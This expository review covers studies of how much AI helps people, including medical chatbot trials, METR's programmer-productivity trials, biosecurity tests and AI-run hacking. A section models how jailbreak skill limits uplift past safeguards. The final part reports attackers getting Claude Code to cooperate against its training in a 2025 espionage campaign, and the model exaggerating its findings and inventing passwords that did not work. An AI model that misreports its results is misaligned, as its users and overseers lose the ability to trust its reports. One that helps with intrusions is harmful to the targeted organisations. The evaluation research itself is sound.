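Three doctors wrote ten short cases of everyday illness, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each case until all three agreed on the right response, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the marking key.

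Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults from across the UK read up to two cases each, chose how to respond and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

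When the models received the full text of a case, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which means it did so no more than about 48 per cent of the time. The control group was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities.

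The models were worse at choosing what to do, averaging 56.3 per cent right. Their users got less than 44.2 per cent right, and their differences from the control group could have been due to chance. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. So the chatbots' uplift was negative for identifying conditions and close to zero for deciding what to do. Copying the models' answers exactly would have improved people's decisions by only about 13 percentage points, because the models were often wrong.

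The marking was lenient, since an answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the key, and this favoured long lists. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, so if the models named more when working alone, the comparison overstates their advantage. The patients were also imaginary. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully than a volunteer paid £2.25, or might be too frightened to describe it well. But the volunteers had all the symptoms written out in front of them, which a real patient doesn't.

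### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also checked whether the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in each conversation, which shows roughly where the right answers disappeared. The last column gives 95 per cent intervals:

| | Model names a relevant condition, given the full case | Model names one while talking to a user | Relevant conditions per final answer |
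|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control group | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

On average, the models' success rate fell from 95 per cent to 69 per cent when a user described the case. It fell again, by at least half, between the conversation and the user's final answer.

Much of the first loss came from missing information. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left out important details in their opening message, and only seven of those mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. One user deliberately held back details to test the model's suggestions against them later, which is a sensible way to check an answer but gives the model less information.

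The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

The second loss came when users had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 per cent were relevant. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34 per cent, so users were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The novices who scored lower on biology questions than the model alone had a similar problem.

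In the table, Llama 3 did best alone, Command R+ did best in conversation, and GPT-4o's users gave the best final answers. Several of these differences are within the margin of error, so the changes in order could be due to chance, and they don't test the ranking claim. But someone who chose a model by its score on the full cases would have had no good reason to expect its users to get the best results.

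### Benchmarks and simulated patients

A developer would normally try to predict these results without recruiting 1,298 people. Bean and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60 per cent. In several instances, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching case. Overall, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results.

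The other method replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far below the 94.9 per cent the models achieved on their own. The simulation therefore reproduced some of the loss, but real people did much worse.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which cases people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one case than on another, real users chose the right response only 2 to 3 points more often. How well simulated patients named the conditions in a case was unrelated to how well real users did. The simulated patients were too alike as well. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten chose the right response or none did.

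Training a simulator on real conversations seems to help. *ChatBench* did this with conversations about multiple-choice exam questions. On questions the simulator hadn't seen, the correlation between its accuracy and that of real users rose from about 0.4 to about 0.64. Before training, its main fault was making too few human mistakes. But a simulator trained on conversations with paid online workers may poorly predict the mistakes of doctors or frightened patients, so researchers still have to choose which population to train it on.

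### Newer models and medically trained users

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but they may not be better at drawing out a patient's story. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after someone has already done the hard part of turning a patient's experience into a tidy case. Doctors do this by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final one in 66 cases.

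The paper also cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. In more than half of the clear emergencies, it advised seeing someone within a day or two instead of going to hospital. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent if family or friends had played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated this test with newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but found that the results depended on how the researchers presented the case. A message in a patient's own words, with no fixed set of answers, could produce different advice from an exam-style prompt. Neither test had human users, so neither shows whether people now get more from chatbots than they did in 2024.

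People with medical training can gain a great deal from language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model got 77.5 per cent of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. For one rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3 per cent and zero.

The students may have gained more than the public partly because they knew how to describe a case and judge an answer, but the cases also differed. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions that many people would recognise or could find on a health website, and they warn that results might differ for rare ones. A model can improve results more when the control group has almost no chance of finding the answer. Medical training doesn't guarantee a large gain. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study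 in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### One ability alone and another with AI

*ChatBench* and a later analysis suggest that some people are better than others at using AI, and not only because they are better at the task.

In *ChatBench*, the correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy on it was about 0.45. If users had been as accurate as the model and differed only by chance, the correlation would have been around 0.9. The model's accuracy correlated even less with how much users improved, at about 0.26. Predictions that combined the model's accuracy with people's accuracy without AI correlated with users' results at only 0.55 to 0.63.

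One reason is that people usually didn't use the chatbot the way a benchmark does. The user asked more or less the original question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34 per cent of conversations. The researchers also looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right by itself but that its users got wrong. In only 36 per cent of those conversations had the model given the right answer and the user submitted a different one. In the rest, the model had given a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the user had asked a related question or left out something important.

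Asking differently sometimes helped. On questions the models nearly always got wrong without a user, some users still reached the right answer, and in almost half of those conversations the model had given them that answer.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) used data from 667 people to estimate how well each person performed with and without AI. It seems to be a reanalysis of data largely from *ChatBench* rather than a new experiment, since the data involve the same two models and the same kinds of question.

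Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It gives every question a difficulty and every person an ability, and the gap between the two determines the person's chance of success. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities. In a simplified form, leaving out the part that represents the AI's own ability,

log-odds of success alone = θ − *d*

log-odds of success with AI = κ − *d*,

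where *d* is the question's difficulty, θ is the person's ability alone and κ is the same person's ability with AI. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) A person's uplift on this scale is κ − θ. If AI helped everyone equally, κ would just be θ plus a constant, and there would be no separate skill to measure.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which Riedl co-wrote, reports that separating the two abilities improved predictive accuracy, with a gain about five times its standard error. The paper found no sign that a person's skill with AI varied between easy and hard questions, so that skill may be fairly general, at least within multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. It could still be specific to chatbots like these two.

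The two abilities are distinct but related. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who did well alone also did best with AI, while those who did worse alone gained the most. As in the hacking trial, part of this difference in gains may come from measuring them in percentage points, because the same boost in log-odds adds fewer points for people who already succeed most of the time.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and doesn't know, was the best predictor of skill with AI. People with more of it did better with AI but no better alone. This fits the medical trial, since a patient who thinks about what the chatbot hasn't been told is more likely to mention the stiff neck. The quality of the AI's answers also varied from moment to moment with how much the same person was taking the AI's perspective. So skill with AI may depend partly on attention and effort, as well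 as on a stable trait.

The *Claims of emergence* paper goes further and says that people with no theory of mind would get no benefit from AI. The estimate is close to zero (−0.07), but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the data don't rule out a substantial benefit. If these figures are log-odds, the upper end would mean that AI doubles such a person's odds of success.

### How much of an upgrade comes from the user

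Users also change how they ask when the model changes. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured how much this matters with OpenAI's image models. In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts each to reproduce a target picture by describing it. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had.

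People with the newer model produced closer copies, by about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer. The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. On their measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the gains over DALL-E 2 users with their own model were:

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | – | +0.0084 |
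| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model gave 51 per cent of the full gain. Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to users changing their prompts.

That split depends on the order of the two changes. If we change the prompts first and the model second, the better prompts add only 0.0020, or 12 per cent of the gain, and the new model adds the other 88 per cent. The order matters because the two changes together gained 0.0060 more than the sum of their separate gains. Over a third of the improvement therefore depends on combining the new model with the better prompts, which illustrates what it means to call uplift relational. The exact share is uncertain, since the estimates are noisy and the 0.0020 could be due to chance.

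It also shows how an evaluator, such as a safety team, could underestimate a new model by reusing prompts written for an older one. Someone who tested DALL-E 3 with prompts written for DALL-E 2 would have found about half of the improvement that users got within 25 minutes.

### Practice and training

None of the participants in the image experiment were expert prompt writers, and they adapted by trial and error. Weaker performers gained more from the better model overall. The part of the gain from changing prompts didn't vary detectably with skill, so the best users weren't the only ones who learned to exploit the new model.

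This was an easy setting to learn in, because people could see after each attempt how close their picture was to the target. A patient who gets bad advice may not find out for weeks, if ever. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), participants in the experiments behind the 2024 meta-analysis typically took part in only one session. The results are therefore weak evidence of what someone could do after months of practice.

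Experience with chatbots is a poor substitute for practice with feedback. Novices in the Active Site laboratory trial who reported more AI experience didn't gain significantly more, whereas the conceptual maps in Anand's self-study experiment narrowed the gap between users. The conversations in the medical trial suggest that a short course could teach people, for example, to give all the symptoms at the start and ask open questions. Teaching them which of the model's suggestions to believe would probably be harder, because that requires some medical knowledge. A good test would train a randomly chosen half of the participants and give everyone the same model.

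### The same model behind a different interface

A developer can also do some of the user's work by changing the interface. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, a third group also used DALL-E 3, but through software that passed each prompt to GPT-4 for rewriting without the participants' knowledge. The rewriting was meant to improve the pictures, but it removed 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 (interval 40 to 76 per cent).

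GPT-4 tended to add details or slightly change the meaning, which is bad for copying a picture exactly. Someone who only wanted an attractive picture of a harbour might have liked the extra detail, so the effect of the interface depends on what the user is trying to do.

The obvious change in medicine is to have the chatbot ask questions, as a doctor would. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, tried this at Google with 130 people who had health questions of their own. Each person used both an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and a "Wayfinding AI" that asked for more context. The order was random, and participants didn't know which was which. They rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful and better suited to their situation. However, Google had both trained it further and changed the screen layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the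 interface. People can also find a conversation helpful and still come away with the wrong diagnosis.

A larger Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), had similar results. It was offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app, and compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that led people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Doctors rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better matched to the patient, and about as safe. The agents' users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. These results are again ratings, and preparing for an appointment is easier than deciding whether one needs an ambulance.

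Better questions from the chatbot would mainly address the first loss in the Oxford trial, the symptoms users left out. Even if users had reported every relevant symptom, they would still have had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions, and they lost more of the right answers at that step. The Wayfinding AI's layout might help a little with this choice, because it keeps the best current answer in a separate column from the questions.

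No single interface is best for every task. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a graphical dashboard for industrial decisions and found no overall difference in accuracy. But the chatbot's accuracy relative to the dashboard's was 10.9 percentage points lower on the hardest task than on the easiest. The chatbot was also faster on the easiest task, but this advantage disappeared as the tasks became more complex. A trial that used only one of these tasks would have given misleading results about both interfaces.

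### Skill at getting past safeguards

A patient needs skill to get a good answer from a model that is willing to help. Someone who wants help with a weapon also has to get past the model's safeguards, which may take a different skill. The safeguards then limit which users get help, although refusals in RAND's hacking trial mostly just meant people had to send more messages.

Suppose that a person who fails to get past the safeguards gains nothing, and that one who succeeds gains as much as if the safeguards weren't there. Then

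uplift with safeguards = *g*(*u*) × uplift without safeguards,

where *g*(*u*) is the chance that person *u* gets past them. Model A in the invented example near the start raised novices' success rate by 20 points and experts' by 5. If novices have a 10 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards and experts have a 60 per cent chance, their uplift becomes 2 points and 3 points. Experts now gain more than novices, although the model's knowledge of the subject hasn't changed.

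The average across a population also depends on whether the people who can get past the safeguards are the same people who would gain most:

average uplift with safeguards = (average *g*) × (average uplift without safeguards) + covariance of the two.

The covariance is positive if the people with the most to gain are the best at getting past safeguards, and negative if they are the worst. A developer who measures uplift with the safeguards off, and separately measures how often people get past them, can't just multiply the two averages. In the example, with equal numbers of novices and experts, that gives 0.35 × 12.5, or about 4.4 points, but the true average is 2.5.

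People who are skilled at jailbreaking don't necessarily know much biology or chemistry. A security researcher may get an answer but not know how to use it, while a biologist who could use it may give up after the second refusal. If a jailbreak takes an expert many hours to find, the safeguards will stop most casual users but may only delay an organised group that can recruit someone with the right skills.

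Measuring safeguards by the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak can also overstate how well they protect against novices. If one skilled person publishes a jailbreak that anyone can copy, a novice's chance of getting past the safeguards may rise suddenly, even though neither the novice nor the model has changed. How long the jailbreak keeps working then matters more than how hard it was to find. To learn which users a safeguarded model can help, evaluators therefore need to measure the skill required to use a jailbreak as well as the skill required to find one.

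## Experienced programmers slowed down by AI

The patients and novices who did badly with chatbots often couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, but METR found that AI could also slow down people who knew their work extremely well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers could use AI for some of their work but not the rest. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had saved them 20 per cent of their time.

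### Sixteen developers in their own code

The developers had an average of five years' experience with their own open-source projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

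Developers were allowed to use AI on 136 tasks and not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They still had search engines for the other tasks, so the 19 per cent slowdown is relative to experts who could search the web.

The developers took an estimated 19 per cent longer on the AI tasks. METR (2026) later gave a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent longer, so a slowdown is likely but its size is uncertain. The raw averages differ by 34 per cent, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the 19 per cent estimate adjusts for this.

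For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they had taken about 80 minutes with it, but they had taken about 119. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the time each task took (about 0.6), so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Outside experts misjudged it too. Economists forecast that AI would save 39 per cent of the time, and machine learning specialists forecast 38 per cent.

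An optional tool can slow people down if they don't know when to ignore it. In the screen recordings METR checked, developers used AI on about five in six of the tasks where they were allowed to. Some also said that AI made the work less tiring, and a person might sensibly accept working more slowly for that reason. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the developers thought AI was making them faster.

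### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The trial was too small to establish any of them firmly.

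METR also labelled what developers were doing, moment by moment, in 84 hours of recordings. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent that time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and they were idle slightly more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 per cent of their time, and waiting took 4 per cent. If a task takes 19 per cent longer, the extra time is about 16 per cent of the new total. AI also saved some coding time, so the new activities must have taken more than 16 per cent. Checking was therefore probably a large part of the added time, but not all of it.

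A simple model shows how the same tool could slow down one programmer and speed up another. Suppose a task takes someone *T* minutes by hand. Asking the AI and checking its answer takes *c* minutes, and the answer is usable with probability *q*. If it isn't usable, the person does the task by hand after all. Then

average time with AI = *c* + (1 − *q*)*T*,

and AI saves time only if *q* is greater than *c*/*T*. With invented numbers for a programmer who knows the code and one who doesn't:

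| | By hand | Asking and checking | With AI, 40% usable | With AI, 90% usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the code | 60 min | 30 min | 66 min | 36 min |
| New to the code | 180 min | 45 min | 153 min | 63 min |

The less reliable AI slows down the expert and helps the newcomer. Because the expert can do the job quickly by hand, they need a usable answer at least half the time to break even, while the newcomer needs one only a quarter of the time. This assumes that both catch every error, which is generous to the newcomer.

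The trial fits this account fairly well. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and they slowed down more on tasks they knew more about. Becker and colleagues think the same tools might well speed people up in small new projects or unfamiliar code. They cite an earlier experiment in which programmers built a very basic web server 56 per cent faster with AI. But METR's trial included no newcomers, so it can't show that newcomers would have worked faster with AI on the same tasks.

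Lack of practice with AI is a less convincing explanation. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Better elicitation might still have helped, since the developers didn't try some ways of making the models more reliable.

If the model is roughly right, a more reliable AI could turn the slowdown into a speedup without any change in the programmer. Willison (2026) describes such a shift in his own work in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. He had to correct Anthropic's coding agent so often that using it wasn't clearly faster, until Claude Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025 and usually got things right. This is one programmer's impression, and METR's trial is a good reason not to rely on such impressions.

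### Harm behind a positive average

Uplift is negative for an individual who does worse with AI, so that *p*₁(*u*) is less than *p*₀(*u*). It is negative for a group when the average effect on its members is below zero, even if some of them gain. It is negative on a task when people do worse at that task on average with AI, even if they do better on other tasks. METR measured negative uplift in speed for a group of 16 developers, but didn't show that AI slowed down every one of them.

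A positive average can hide people whom AI harms. Suppose 50 of 100 people would succeed at a task without AI and 60 would succeed with it. For simplicity, suppose also that each person's result in each condition is fixed. Here are two of the ways this could happen:

| | Nobody harmed | Many harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 50 | 20 |
| Succeed only with AI | 10 | 40 |
| Succeed only without AI | 0 | 30 |
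| Fail either way | 40 | 10 |

The average uplift is 10 percentage points in both columns, but in the second, AI makes 30 people fail who would have succeeded without it. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases with an ordinary trial, because it tests each person only with AI or only without it. They can do better by giving each person many similar tasks and allowing AI on some of them, as METR did. But METR had only about 15 tasks per developer, too few to measure one person's uplift with much confidence.

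### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They completed more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that the results were unreliable:

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
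|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so those who expected AI to help most were the most likely to decline to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably reduced participation further. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

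This kind of selection can hide a large gain. Suppose AI halves the time for half of someone's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves a quarter of the person's time overall. But if the person submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as speeding up developers materially. A speed-up seems likely given which developers and tasks were missing from the trial, but its size is very uncertain, because neither estimate rules out a small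 slowdown.

Uplift for the returning developers may have gone from negative to positive in less than a year. They still knew their projects well, so better tools are the most likely explanation, but the tasks had also changed and only ten of the original 16 developers returned.

An outside reanalysis of METR's public data, which looked for differences between tasks and between developers, found an overall speed-up of 6 per cent. The speed-up was 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the others. The developer who gained most was an estimated 25 per cent faster. The analyst gave no uncertainty intervals for these figures and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. A rough correction for the missing tasks and developers, deliberately tilted towards large gains, raised the overall speed-up to about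 20 per cent. This figure is better read as an illustration than as an estimate, because no reanalysis can recover what the missing developers would have done.

### Felt gains and measured gains

People still report much larger gains than these. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median worker said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of that figure. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticises Anthropic for relying on a staff survey about how useful a model was, partly on the grounds that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

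Programmers who feel that AI has sped them up a lot aren't always wrong, though. METR distinguishes between uplift on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. Suppose a programmer uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. AI made that task ten times faster, but if the chart is only slightly useful and the programmer would never have spent ten hours on it, the value of the day's work may barely have changed.

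Counting output can also overstate uplift. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR argued that this plausibly meant a more than twofold uplift for individual researchers. That is a large effect, but Kwa did not treat eight times the code as eight times the productivity.

AI may also create extra work for a programmer's colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the software company Faros on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individuals gained, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. Faros sells tools for measuring these things, and the data don't come from a randomized trial, but they suggest how a developer could be right to feel faster even if their team is no faster.

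### Comparing one model with another

METR's pilot of November 2026 found a speed-up of 1.8 times from Fable 5 over Opus 4.6. It avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI, and it gave everyone the same program to improve so that nobody could hold back the tasks where AI would help most.

The speed-up says nothing by itself about how either group would have done without AI. For the same people and task,

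speed-up from Fable over no AI = 1.8 × speed-up from Opus over no AI.

If Opus made people twice as fast as they were without AI, Fable would make them 3.6 times as fast. If people took 19 per cent longer with Opus than without AI, Fable would make them about 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI. If Opus halved their speed, they would still be slower with Fable than without AI. That last case is unlikely with 2026 models, but the pilot couldn't have detected it. The 1.8 figure also applies only to one task and to the level of performance the Opus group reached after eight hours. The ratio could be different at another level, because improvements to a program often get harder to find.

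*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), a much larger comparison, found no clear gain from Fable 5. In June, a US export control directive shut off access to the model for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a well-known coding benchmark. Hua followed 297 of these users and 8,908 developers who never used Fable 5. The share of Fable 5 users' code changes that became part of a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

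This measure had little room to improve, because projects had already accepted about 93 per cent of these developers' changes before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers who wrote them had accepted 95 per cent themselves. The number of changes is a better test, and it hardly moved either. Fable users made 5.0 per day during the ban and 5.2 after it. But people who save time can spend it on harder problems or finish early, and neither would show up in a count. Fable 5 also appeared on only 27 per cent of their changes after the ban. So Hua's result doesn't contradict METR's, and because everyone had some model throughout, it doesn't show that AI gives programmers no uplift.

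### Different ways to do worse

The developers seem to have lost time mostly to checking and correcting output they could see was poor. Other users do worse because they accept wrong advice, as novices in the laboratory trial did when planning their DNA work. The best-known example is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better answers. The researchers also designed a business problem that the model tended to get wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70 per cent of those with AI and 60 per cent of those who had AI and some training in using it.

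The researchers chose that problem because AI would fail at it, so the result doesn't show how often consultants go wrong in ordinary work. But it shows that the same model can give the same kind of user positive uplift on one task and negative uplift on another. It also suggests that training in prompting isn't enough unless it teaches people when to distrust the answer.

Distraction slows programmers down even when the AI's advice is good. METR's developers were idle slightly more often with AI, and people who start another job while an agent works have to remember where they were when they come back. People can also end up doing more than they planned when they use AI. The developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI. But those who said their tasks had grown slowed down less than the others, so the extra work probably wasn't the main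 cause of the slowdown.

False confidence makes the other problems last longer. A developer who noticed the slowdown could have stopped using the AI tool, and a consultant who doubted the AI's answer could have redone the analysis.

Displaced skill takes longer to appear. Someone who lets AI do the work may understand it less well, or gradually lose the ability to do it alone. One developer in METR's study compared going back to working without AI with having to walk across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Loss of skill can even make uplift look larger. Suppose someone succeeds 80 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent with AI. If a year of relying on AI cuts their success rate alone to 60 per cent and their rate with AI stays the same, uplift rises from 5 percentage points to 25.

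### Attackers who get bad advice

In biosecurity too, experts with AI can do worse than experts without it, at least in very small studies. In *Foundation Models May Exhibit Staged Progression in Novel CBRN Threat Disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked biologists with graduate training to work out the consequences of a biological threat that nobody had publicly described. The ten who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28 on average, and the two who had only web search scored 43, but the control group was too small for the difference to mean much. More usefully, the same model scored 80 when someone who already understood the threat wrote the prompts, so the biologists' low scores didn't show that the model was incapable of the reasoning. A smaller model scored 5 even with that person's help.

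A model can make other people safer by misleading an attacker who could have succeeded alone, if the attacker doesn't notice the error and fails harmlessly. But misleading a beginner with a 1 per cent chance of success can lower that chance by only one percentage point. A 40 per cent chance could fall much further, but an attacker that capable is also more likely to spot the error. A failed attempt can still hurt people, and an attacker who survives it may learn from it.

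Bad advice can also encourage more people to try. Suppose 100 people would attempt a task without AI and 2 per cent would succeed. If AI cuts the success rate to 1 per cent but makes the task look manageable enough that 300 people try, the expected number of successes rises from two to three. A trial that measured only the success rate would show negative uplift.

Attackers can also stop using a model that isn't helping them. In the second column of the earlier table, 60 of the 100 people succeed with AI. If the 30 people it harms stopped using it and everyone else continued, 90 would succeed. METR's study of developers shows that people may not notice when a tool slows them down, but they are more likely to notice when they fail outright.

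Better models will make these errors rarer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that misled novices in the laboratory trial. Companies have good reason to fix such mistakes, which also mislead students, doctors and biologists doing legitimate work. A safety assessment that relies on a model giving bad advice could therefore be out of date by the next release.

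## Cyberattacks run mostly by AI agents

Patients in the Oxford trial didn't use many of the chatbots' right answers when they made their own decisions. This is less likely with an AI agent, which uses tools to carry out many steps itself while its user mostly sets the goal. Uplift might therefore depend less on who the user is with agents. Hacking is a good test case because most of the work happens on a computer, and criminals and spies already use agents for it.

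### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a few. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

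Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that the human operators contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. The operators chose the targets and got the AI to cooperate despite training meant to prevent it. They also decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

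These percentages describe who did the work, which is different from uplift. If an attack fails without a well-chosen target, the person who chose the target was essential, even if the choice took two minutes. There was also no control group, and a state-sponsored team might have broken into some of the same organisations without AI, but more slowly.

The operators also had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

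Some security experts doubted the whole account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called it a marketing stunt, and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others recognise the attackers. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than anyone else. Others had found that agents couldn't yet complete multi-step tasks without human help, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

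Beaumont's complaint was fair, because outsiders couldn't check the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. Tentler's objection depends on a model giving everyone roughly the same help, but in other fields some people have got far more out of the same model than others. The claim that agents couldn't manage several steps alone is now out of date, though it may have been reasonable in late 2025.

### Agents in less skilled hands

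*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied "script kiddies", attackers with little skill who rely on programs that other people wrote and who have the most to gain from AI. The researchers designed eight simple hacking tasks and tested ten models from mid-2025 on them. The models rarely refused to help, and most produced code that worked.

In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, either with code from a model or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (interval 0.16 to 1.71). In a second analysis, which compared the effects task by task, the estimated chance that a random person with the code would do better than a random person without it was 59 per cent, where 50 would mean no difference. The interval was 46 to 72 per cent, which includes 50, so the evidence for uplift is moderate.

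Weaker participants gained more. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 per cent of their gap to the top performers. Some of this gain could be regression to the mean. People who do badly on one attempt have often been unlucky, so they tend to do better on another attempt even without help.

These novices still had to do some of the work themselves. RAND's retest of its hacking challenges comes closer to full autonomy. Claude Code solved all of them for less than $20 in total. Sperisen and colleagues put no real knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only when a program froze.

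The retest used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so it can't show how much of the improvement on the original trial came from autonomy. RAND's researchers also ran the agents themselves, whereas a novice might fail to install the software or to notice that a program had frozen. One model also started from progress that a different model had already made against the same system.

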